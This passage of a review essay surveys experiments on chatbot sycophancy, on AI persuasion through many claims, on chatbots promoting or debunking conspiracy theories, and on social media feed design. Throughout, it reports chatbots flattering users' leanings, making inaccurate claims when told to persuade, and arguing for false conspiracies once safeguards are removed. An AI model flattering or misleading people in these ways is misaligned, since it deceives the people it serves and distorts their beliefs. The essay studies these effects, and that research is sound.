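Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that a chatbot's instructions made no detectable difference to how often people changed their opinions. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personas: an "objective" one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, and a default with no special instructions. In tests without human participants, however, when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective persona ended up right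 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

Two hundred people then discussed content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, each with one of the personas. Opinions changed in 36% to 39% of discussions with each persona. Confidence varied more by persona, falling in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the default, though the evidence for an overall difference between the four personas was weaker (*p* = 0.056 after correction for multiple tests). Confidence also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the strongly sycophantic persona, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more agreement always makes people surer. With only about 50 people per persona, the study could easily have missed effects as small as those Rathje and colleagues found.

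### Choices that moved closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30, many with real money at stake. The study included a control condition with no chatbot. In one decision, participants chose how much of $3 to give to a stranger. In others, they divided money between savings and a share fund, or worked out how much tax someone owed.

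Participants first said which way they were leaning on each decision. They then either decided straight away or chatted for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some chats, the chatbot had instructions meant to make it resemble ordinary ChatGPT. In others, it had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

The ordinary version was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet chatting with it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. Across the 30 tasks, their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot, and the gap was 0.22 smaller after a chat with the ordinary version, a reduction of about a fifth. If people had taken the chatbot's arguments at face value, the gap would have widened, because those inclined to give the stranger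 a lot would have given even more and those inclined to give little would have given even less.

In the more sycophantic version, 77% of the arguments supported the participant's leaning. The gap was then only 0.03 smaller than without a chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance. So the extra sycophancy cancelled most of the convergence that the advice otherwise produced, but it didn't push people further apart than they would have been without a chatbot.

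With the ordinary chatbot, the gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. The one marginally significant increase was in a task that asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. The gap narrowed about as much in tasks that involved moral questions as in the other tasks, and the same was true of tasks with no correct answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Only 10% predicted that it would narrow the gap by as much as it did. The researchers had just answered questions about sycophancy, which may have made them more pessimistic. The effect was also smaller in the version used for this comparison, at 0.13 standard deviations, because that version used how sure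 people were in three yes-or-no tasks instead of what they chose.

Convergence could be an artefact if chatting makes people choose more randomly, because random changes pull extreme choices towards the middle. Conlon and Schwardmann saw some sign of this in the yes-or-no tasks, but in most other tasks choices were far from the ends of the scale. Randomness also wouldn't make answers more accurate, yet the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer.

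Convergence is less clearly good where there is no correct answer. If a generous person and a stingy one both move towards the middle, they become more alike, but neither has necessarily made a better choice. Participants in these tasks became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but the experiment could not show whether that extra confidence was justified.

### How users might discount flattery

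Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to be sycophantic and correct for it. In their model, two users with different initial views consult a chatbot that has its own information about the best answer. The chatbot shifts its message towards what each user already thinks. A user who knows roughly how large the shift is can undo it and recover the information.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that Ann and Ben are each deciding how much of $100 to invest. Ann leans towards $80 and Ben towards $20, so they start $60 apart. The chatbot's honest estimate is $50, but it moves its advice $10 towards each person's leaning, suggesting $60 to Ann and $40 to Ben. Both expect this, correct for the $10 shift and arrive at $50. If they give that estimate the same weight as their own view, Ann invests $65 and Ben $35. They end up $30 apart, as they would with an honest chatbot.

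With these numbers, the general rule is:

final gap = $30 + (actual slant − expected slant)

| Actual slant | Slant the users expect | Final gap |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $30 |
| $25 | $25 | $30 |
| $10 | $0 | $40 |
| $25 | $10 | $45 |
| $45 | $10 | $65 |

Sycophancy does no harm here as long as users correctly anticipate how much of it there will be. An unusually sycophantic chatbot makes people converge less, as the extra instruction did in the experiment. Ann and Ben end up further apart than they began only when the unexpected part of the slant exceeds $30.

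The model also predicts that people who underestimate sycophancy will converge less. Participants who used AI less than once a week did converge less than the others. This fits the prediction if people learn to expect flattery by using AI. But Conlon and Schwardmann didn't assign how often participants used AI, and frequent users may differ from occasional ones in other ways.

Convergence alone isn't evidence that people discount what a chatbot tells them. In the third row of the table, Ann and Ben take everything the chatbot tells them at face value and still end up closer together. The ordinary chatbot in the experiment gave people some arguments against their leaning, which may have changed their minds whether or not they allowed for its slant.

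Other experiments suggest that people don't recognize sycophancy. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study thought sycophantic chatbots were unbiased. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often called them "objective" or "fair", and in one experiment, agreement had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective. Nobody has shown that people discount advice out of habit without being able to say that it was biased, though this is possible.

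Discounting also works only if the chatbot's advice depends on its own estimate. If it only repeated Ann's $80 and Ben's $20 back to them, they could not work out that estimate, however much they subtracted. Discounting would not work on Batista and Griffiths's simulated chatbot either, because it takes its examples from the user's own guess.

### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different outcomes and compared sycophantic chatbots with different alternatives, so they contradict one another less than their titles suggest.

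| Study | What it measured | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Views of one's own part in a quarrel | Critical replies | Agreement made people surer they were right |
| Rathje and colleagues | Political attitudes | A chat about pets | Instructed agreement made attitudes more extreme; the default chatbot had no significant effect |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Choices in 30 tasks | No chat | The default chatbot made choices converge; extra sycophancy removed most of the effect |
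| Naveed and Fain | Opinions on three policies | The default chatbot | No detectable difference in how often opinions changed |

The choice of comparison group probably affects these results a good deal. In the gun control experiment, the validating chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 points and the questioning one lowered it by 2.28. A study with only those two groups would have found a difference of about 5 points, nearly half of it due to the questioning chatbot. The same could be true of the quarrels, where criticism may have moved people as much as agreement did. If so, the agreeable chatbot would be about half as harmful as the figures suggest, and the critical one would account for the rest of the difference.

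The default chatbots look fairly harmless in politics and economic decisions. Their effect on personal conflicts is harder to judge, because none of these experiments compared a default chatbot with no chatbot for people in the middle of a quarrel. This is the most important gap, since many people ask for advice in that situation.

There is some reason to expect worse results when people ask chatbots about quarrels. A chatbot can work out the answer to a tax question, so even its slanted advice contains information the user lacks, but it has only one side's account of a quarrel. It can suggest how the other person may have felt, but the agreeable replies tended to leave this out. In the Ann and Ben example, the chatbot would have almost no estimate of its own, so they would gain little by correcting for its slant. The moral tasks used by Conlon and Schwardmann don't settle the matter, because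 deciding how much to give an anonymous stranger involves no grievance and no need to justify oneself. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may be more harmful where people's identities are involved.

Attitudes may also be easier to shift than choices. Someone who moves a slider towards "I was right" loses nothing, whereas a bad investment or a wrong tax estimate loses money. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because the default chatbot left political attitudes largely unchanged.

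Nearly all these conversations were also short. Participants in the policy discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges, and the chats about decisions lasted about three minutes. The simulated delusional spirals took at least twelve exchanges, so short experiments cannot confirm or rule them out.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, they ran five experiments with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. They report that a sycophantic chatbot provided immediate emotional support but changed how people approached their closest relationships. To isolate the effect of agreement, they compared it with a chatbot that presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing, which is a better comparison than a critical chatbot. They measured how people felt about human company,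 so the result doesn't show whether weeks of agreement strengthen false beliefs.

### Whether people prefer to be flattered

Several experiments suggest that users like sycophancy, which would give companies a reason to keep it even when it does harm. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated agreeable replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. They also trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones.

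In a study by Hall and Hart, published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, 438 people discussed a relationship problem of their own with a chatbot that validated their thinking, challenged it or had no special instructions. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees") that people liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

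People can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they may write more when challenged just because they have to defend themselves. In Naveed and Fain's second study, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them with a chatbot's feedback. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words to each email, compared with about 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic one. Despite the extra words, another model scored the two groups' final emails about the same, although the tasks may have been too easy to show a difference.

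Hall and Hart's default chatbot was about as appealing and enjoyable as the validating one, and it produced similarly low engagement. A preference for agreement over challenge therefore gives companies no clear reason to make their chatbots more agreeable than they already are. Similarly, in Batista and Griffiths's number-rule experiment, people did about as poorly with a default chatbot as with one told to confirm their guesses.

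Two studies directly tested demand for sycophantic chatbots and found none. In the policy discussions run by Naveed and Fain, participants rated the objective persona lower than the default and the two sycophantic personas for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default. But neither sycophantic persona scored significantly better than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust.

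Conlon and Schwardmann asked people whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision. They carried out a few participants' choices, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. People were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more sycophantic version again than the ordinary one, though this difference was only marginally significant. They also rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. All of these differences are tiny. By comparison, people were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o, so the quality of the model mattered more to them than the extra agreement.

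The findings fit together if people dislike being challenged, are comfortable with the agreement that chatbots already offer and gain nothing from more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann think that companies may already have found the level of sycophancy users like best. In their comparison, all 102 models were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. This suggests that market pressure won't make sycophancy much worse, but also that a company that reduced it could lose users.

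How much a company would lose depends on what people dislike about a critical chatbot. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether their participants objected to the disagreement or to how the objective persona expressed it, because their instructions to the chatbot changed both. In the experiment that separated facts from validation, validation made the chatbot enjoyable, while one-sided facts hardened people's views. A chatbot might therefore keep much of its appeal if it stayed warm while giving people both sides of an argument.

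People also seem to want different things from a chatbot at different times. When Conlon and Schwardmann let participants choose which decisions to discuss with a chatbot, they were more likely to ask for help with problems that were complex or had a correct answer, and less likely to ask about moral ones. They tended to choose the conversations they later rated as more useful. But the researchers had set the tasks, and someone who opens a chatbot after an argument with a partner may want comfort more than information.

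## Experiments on persuasion by many claims

In the experiments on flattery, one-sided facts hardened political views more than praise did. A chatbot can produce such facts much faster than anyone can check them, so it might persuade people by overwhelming them. Large experiments show that chatbots persuade better when they use facts in their arguments. It is less clear whether this is because people get more claims than they can weigh.

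### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

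Each model followed one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Telling the model to use facts and evidence moved opinion most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies that psychologists have recommended, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

Giving the model personal data about the listener added only 0.4 points. Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more than that. After a month, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

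The researchers also had software check 466,769 of the models' claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The software rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy fell in the most persuasive settings. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the same instruction reduced accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

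Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. With that combination, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average setting. A listener would hear about seven inaccurate claims instead of one. If each claim took 15 minutes to check, like the voter's tax figures, checking every claim in the conversation, accurate or not, would take more than five hours.

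### Whether the number of claims matters

Strategies that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive. The average correlation was 0.77, and each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. But the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. The interval is wide partly because there were only eight strategies to compare.

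Random assignment shows that the instruction to use facts increased persuasion, but it doesn't show that the number of claims was the reason, because the instruction also changed what the model talked about. Something besides the number of claims also seems to matter. One kind of training, in which software picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies, made two open models, one small and one large, 2.3 points more persuasive on average but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for less than a fifth of the improvement.

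More claims can also mean more good evidence. Based on the figures for GPT-4o, a listener heard roughly 15 accurate claims and ten inaccurate ones when the model used facts to argue, compared with at most eight accurate and two inaccurate ones otherwise. A listener who changed their mind because of the accurate claims may have been responding sensibly to evidence.

A more direct test limits how much the chatbot can say. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) first compared chatbots with people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. The chatbots still moved opinion by 4.6 points more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

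The researchers then made the chatbots write at about the debaters' length and speed. Claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the effect on opinion fell by 4.2 points. The slowed chatbots did no better than debaters who had practised against the full-speed version. Listeners also rated their arguments weaker and felt they had learned less.

This is good evidence that the amount a chatbot can say matters, but the test changed length, speed and the number of claims together. A 55-word reply leaves little room to explain a claim or answer an objection, so the arguments may have become worse as well as fewer. The number of claims alone doesn't explain the debaters' results either. With practice, they made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of four or five. The slowed chatbots made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the debaters.

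Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, however, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Each claim may persuade people a little more, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener, or people may treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. Only the last clearly bypasses people's reasoning. It resembles the earlier finding that longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

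### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Facts from a chatbot can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why, then discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Belief in the theory fell substantially, and the effect lasted at least two months.

To find out why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time in *Just the Facts*. The 1,290 participants in their first experiment rated their belief at about 82 out of 100 on average before the conversation.

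| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Ordinary arguments against the theory | 10.9 points |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| A warning that the chatbot would try to change the participant's mind | 9.1 points |
| Instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the last version was clearly less persuasive than the ordinary one, and the difference was large. The chatbot was about as friendly as before, but instead of giving facts, it told stories, drew analogies and appealed to participants' feelings.

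The shorter replies contained about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, with no detectable loss of effect. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so it doesn't rule out a small loss. But if each claim were worth 0.3 points, as in the political experiments, removing eight or nine claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.5 points. That is outside the 95% interval, which runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.9. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different methods to count claims and dealt with different kinds of belief. Still, it suggests that the relevance of a chatbot's evidence matters more than the amount.

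In a second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, 23% of those who began by believing the theory ended up thinking it was probably false, compared with 1.5% of those who had chatted about something unrelated. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. People who received the single message could reread it and faced no flood of replies, so overwhelming them seems a poor explanation for most of the effect.

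### Persuasion with false claims

If people respond to good evidence, a chatbot should be more persuasive when it argues for the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued for or against it. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

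| Version of GPT-4o | Share of claims for the theory that were false | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Ordinary | 22.8% | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| With instructions to argue accurately | 5.9% | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

In the first two versions, the chatbot was not clearly more persuasive on average when it argued for the truth, but arguments against a theory led to more very large shifts in belief. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while 7% moved that far towards it.

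Instructing the chatbot to argue accurately made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, although it still made about 12 relevant, checkable claims per conversation. The number of claims hardly changed, so their content mattered. The drop was partly because the chatbot failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of those conversations, often arguing against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it was 64% as effective as the ordinary version. It could still mislead people by leaving out context, much like the simulated chatbot that stated only true facts but chose which ones to report.

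Listeners seem to be poor at noticing false claims during a conversation. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This fits the idea that many claims overwhelm listeners, but someone could also miss a single false claim about an unfamiliar subject.

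Lying may not help the persuader much, though. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model explicitly told to make things up was no more persuasive than one given ordinary instructions to use facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the result fits the researchers' suggestion that false claims are a by-product of trying to produce many facts quickly.

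Corrections work at least as quickly as the original persuasion. After participants talked with the version without safeguards, a second chatbot told them that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell to about six points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, however, people rarely receive a correction within minutes.

### How long the effects last, and whether people act on them

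People who accept claims because they have no time to think about them may change back later. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed listeners again five to ten months after their conversations with chatbots and human debaters. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the debaters' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The chatbots kept at least as large a share of their effect as the debaters did, so there was no sign that their persuasion was unusually shallow. But so little of either effect remained that the comparison is weak evidence.

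Changing an opinion is also different from changing behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that people who felt they had learned more changed their attitudes more, but were no more likely to act. Giving information about the issue was among the most effective ways to change attitudes, but the least effective way to get people to sign a petition.

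Information can prompt people to act if it tells them what their action would achieve. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a chatbot explained what small donations to Save the Children could accomplish, and listeners decided how much of a £1 bonus to give. The chatbot raised donations by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. A chatbot's advantage can therefore extend to real money, though the sums were tiny and neither effect was detectable when people decided again about four and a half months later.

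### Writing suggestions that change the writer's opinion

A system can influence people with very few claims if it chooses which ones they consider. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. Their posts moved towards the assistant's position, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

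*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom were unaware that the suggestions were biased. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called it "the subtlest of manipulations". The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

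In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but a biased assistant had chosen the ideas they were judging. Suppose someone can think of three good arguments for standardised tests and three against. If the assistant keeps suggesting the arguments in favour, she can judge each one sensibly and still write a lopsided essay. She may then infer her own opinion from the essay.

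This explanation is plausible, though *Reactive Writers* doesn't establish that the selection of ideas caused the change in opinion. The explanation also describes a different problem from information overload, because having time to check every suggestion wouldn't help if the missing arguments never came to mind.

### Vigilance and fluent text

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has argued that people are much harder to fool than these results might suggest. He draws on Dan Sperber and colleagues' theory of epistemic vigilance, which holds that people check what they hear while making sense of it. They consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what they already know. Mercier cites propaganda, advertising and religious missions, which mostly fail to change minds. On this view, good arguments can persuade people, but a stranger who contradicts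 their beliefs usually won't change their minds.

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, accepts that these defences work against people but suggests that they may not work against chatbots. A person who speaks fluently about tax law has usually studied it, so fluency is a reasonable sign of knowledge, but a language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Its patience and warmth require no effort, and it has no obvious interest in the listener's decision, unlike a salesman on commission. Maynard calls these traits "honest non-signals" because they are real but don't indicate what they would in a person.

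*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) makes a similar argument about reputation. When people are confidently wrong, their reputations tend to suffer over time, which makes human confidence somewhat informative. Training a model to sound confident removes this link between confidence and accuracy.

Maynard presents this as an untested hypothesis. He cites the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues as showing that AI messages persuade better than human ones, but those experiments had no human persuaders. The later contest with debaters did compare the two, although listeners didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

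Several results suggest that fluency and warmth are not enough to persuade people. The slowed chatbots still wrote fluently but did no better than the debaters, and the friendly chatbot without facts barely changed conspiracy beliefs. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human, so the apparent neutrality of a machine isn't essential either. These results favour Mercier's view that people respond to arguments.

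People seem less vigilant against false arguments. Those who were unsure about a conspiracy theory moved about as far towards it as away from it, and listeners rarely noticed which persuaders were inaccurate. Maynard's hypothesis could help explain this, since a chatbot's false claims are as well written as its true ones. But a simpler explanation is that people can't verify unfamiliar facts during a conversation, whoever states them.

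People seem more careful about what they say in public. In the last experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory reduced the share who would post in support of it by about 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by at most nine points with any of the four models, and no increase was statistically significant. This fits Mercier's view, because spreading a falsehood can damage a person's reputation.

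Maynard expects a warning to make people more vigilant, and the evidence is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its persuasion, but the warning in the conspiracy experiment had no detectable effect. A warning may matter less when the chatbot has strong evidence, or the conspiracy experiment may have been too small to detect an effect.

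Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and are confident that they would notice a problem. The evidence so far suggests the opposite. Across the four experiments on promoting and debunking conspiracy theories, frequent AI users were harder to persuade in either direction, and more educated people were slightly harder to persuade. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. However, all the participants were talking to a chatbot that had been instructed to change their minds, while Maynard is mainly concerned with assistants that people consult for help.

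## Field experiments on social media feeds

Field experiments on feeds change what people see on their own phones and accounts, often for weeks, whereas the experiments on persuasion put people into conversations or writing tasks that researchers had designed. Researchers have used field experiments to test whether feeds keep people scrolling for longer than they want and change what they believe. There is good evidence of unwanted use, but less evidence about which features cause it. The effects on belief are smaller and depend a lot on what the experiment changes.

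### Habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) separate two causes of overuse. One is habit, as using an app today increases the wish to use it tomorrow. The other is a self-control problem, as people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 the economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and an app recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

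To test for habit, the researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that.

To test for self-control problems, they let another random group set daily limits on each app, which people usually couldn't override immediately. Although nobody paid them to use the limits, 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature, which they would have had no reason to do if they expected to stop when they meant to.

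People predicted their own use fairly well. The control group underestimated it by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. The error was consistent but small compared with the 22 minutes that the limits removed. People also predicted quite accurately how long the effect of the payments would last, but they didn't act on this knowledge. They heard about the payments three weeks in advance and hardly cut down early, although doing so would have made the payments easier to earn.

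Overconfidence therefore seems to explain only a little of the overuse. In the two-self model, people who foresee a bad visit stay away, but the participants foresaw most of their overuse and kept using the apps. That makes sense if they still found the apps worth having.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. The experiment measured only 22 of those minutes. The rest comes from an economic model in which overuse on one day makes the habit stronger the next day. That part of the estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade, and most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a larger figure.

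People also differ widely from the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, report that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The brief values the average loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. But it also cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a platform and still be better off for having it.

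Cutting down made people at most slightly happier with their lives. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. The limits had no clear effect on the index.

The researchers also helped people set limits that matched their own ideal use, and they expect that a limit feature would have done less without this help. Because they didn't change the feeds, the experiment can't show how much of the overuse comes from ranking, from notifications or from having a phone within reach.

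### Rankings and stated preferences

A platform's ranking could hold people's attention with posts they would rather not see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this with 806 Twitter users. They collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The second set provided a comparison, since someone with an angry feed may simply follow angry people. Users then said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one.

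Twitter's internal tests found that its ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed did. But users liked the ranked posts only slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 standard deviations), and they liked the ranked political posts less (0.18 standard deviations). The ranked political posts also expressed much more anger, and they left users feeling worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side.

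This is fairly good evidence that the ranking served people political posts they didn't want. The evidence is weaker for other posts, since users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall.

Asking people what they want has its own drawbacks. Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each user from the ten posts the user had rated highest out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The result might be different with more than twenty posts, because civil posts by opponents may have been rare in such a small pool.

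In a newer study, Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and compared the answers with their feeds (Stanford University, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, 2026). The algorithmic feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to engagement, because people reply to posts that annoy them.

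People may still want to see posts that conflict with their values. A committed pacifist, for example, may want to know what the arms industry is saying. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to testing what people would choose. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people used controls to set how much weight their feeds should give to each value. The resulting feeds differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds.

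### Autoplay, endless scrolling and short video

Autoplay is easier to test than ranking, because users can turn it off and leave everything else as it was. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), 38 Netflix users turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days and another 38 left it on. Netflix normally starts the next episode after five seconds. Without autoplay, viewers took about 24 seconds longer between episodes, and their sessions, usually about 56 minutes long, were 17.6 minutes shorter. They also watched 21 minutes less a day.

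These effects are surprisingly large for such a small change, and with 38 people in each group they could easily be overestimates. Both groups watched more per day during the study than before it, probably because the study made them think about Netflix, so the 21 minutes is how much less one group's viewing rose than the other's. Many participants also shared their accounts, so some of the viewing wasn't theirs.

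It is less clear that the extra viewing was unwanted. Before the study, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, often because they didn't want to reach for the remote. About a third planned to leave it off. Both groups decided without knowing how much less they had watched. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, and engaging if they would choose to keep it. By that test, autoplay is addictive for some viewers and engaging for others.

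Trials on scrolling have mostly added interruptions instead of removing the endless feed. In the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting social media habits* (2025), 269 people aged 13 to 17 spent six weeks using apps with small pauses that made them aware of their screen time. Their use fell significantly, particularly during school hours, and they had more time for sleep at night. They didn't feel that the apps had become worse or that they were missing out, which suggests that they hadn't much valued the time they stopped spending there. *Can't Stop* (2026) also kept the endless feed for its 104 participants, and tested interruptions that included spots spreading across the screen and vibrations that grew stronger. Neither experiment can show how long people would scroll if the feed ended.

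A British government trial in May 2026 gave 309 households with teenagers one of three restrictions: a 15-minute daily limit on each app, a night-time curfew, or a ban on social media apps. According to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*, all three groups reported better sleep, mood and concentration, though many teenagers felt cut off from their friends. Teenagers who know they are in a trial about the harms of social media may expect to feel better, so these reports are weak evidence on their own.

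For short video, the best evidence comes from records of phone use. *Short-form video platforms drive mobile overuse* compared Americans who started using TikTok with others who started using Instagram or Facebook before those platforms had short videos. Short video increased total phone use by up to 17%, so it didn't just replace time on other apps. But people who chose TikTok may have differed from the others in ways the records don't capture, and despite the paper's title, longer use isn't necessarily overuse.

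### Whether feeds are supernormal stimuli

One explanation for this is that feeds are supernormal stimuli, like Tinbergen's giant plaster egg. To test this as cleanly as he did, researchers would have to vary one feature of a feed, such as the number of likes on a post, while keeping everything else the same. The explanation would be supported if people responded most strongly to a level beyond anything they would meet offline.

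None of the field experiments does this, and several of their results can be explained without the idea. The Netflix viewers had the same shows to choose from with and without autoplay, so the shows can't explain why one group had longer sessions. *WatchLens* (2026) kept the videos and the interface the same and changed only how the system chose recommendations on the page where a video plays. Recommending similar videos made people watch for longer. Both experiments changed how easily one item led to the next.

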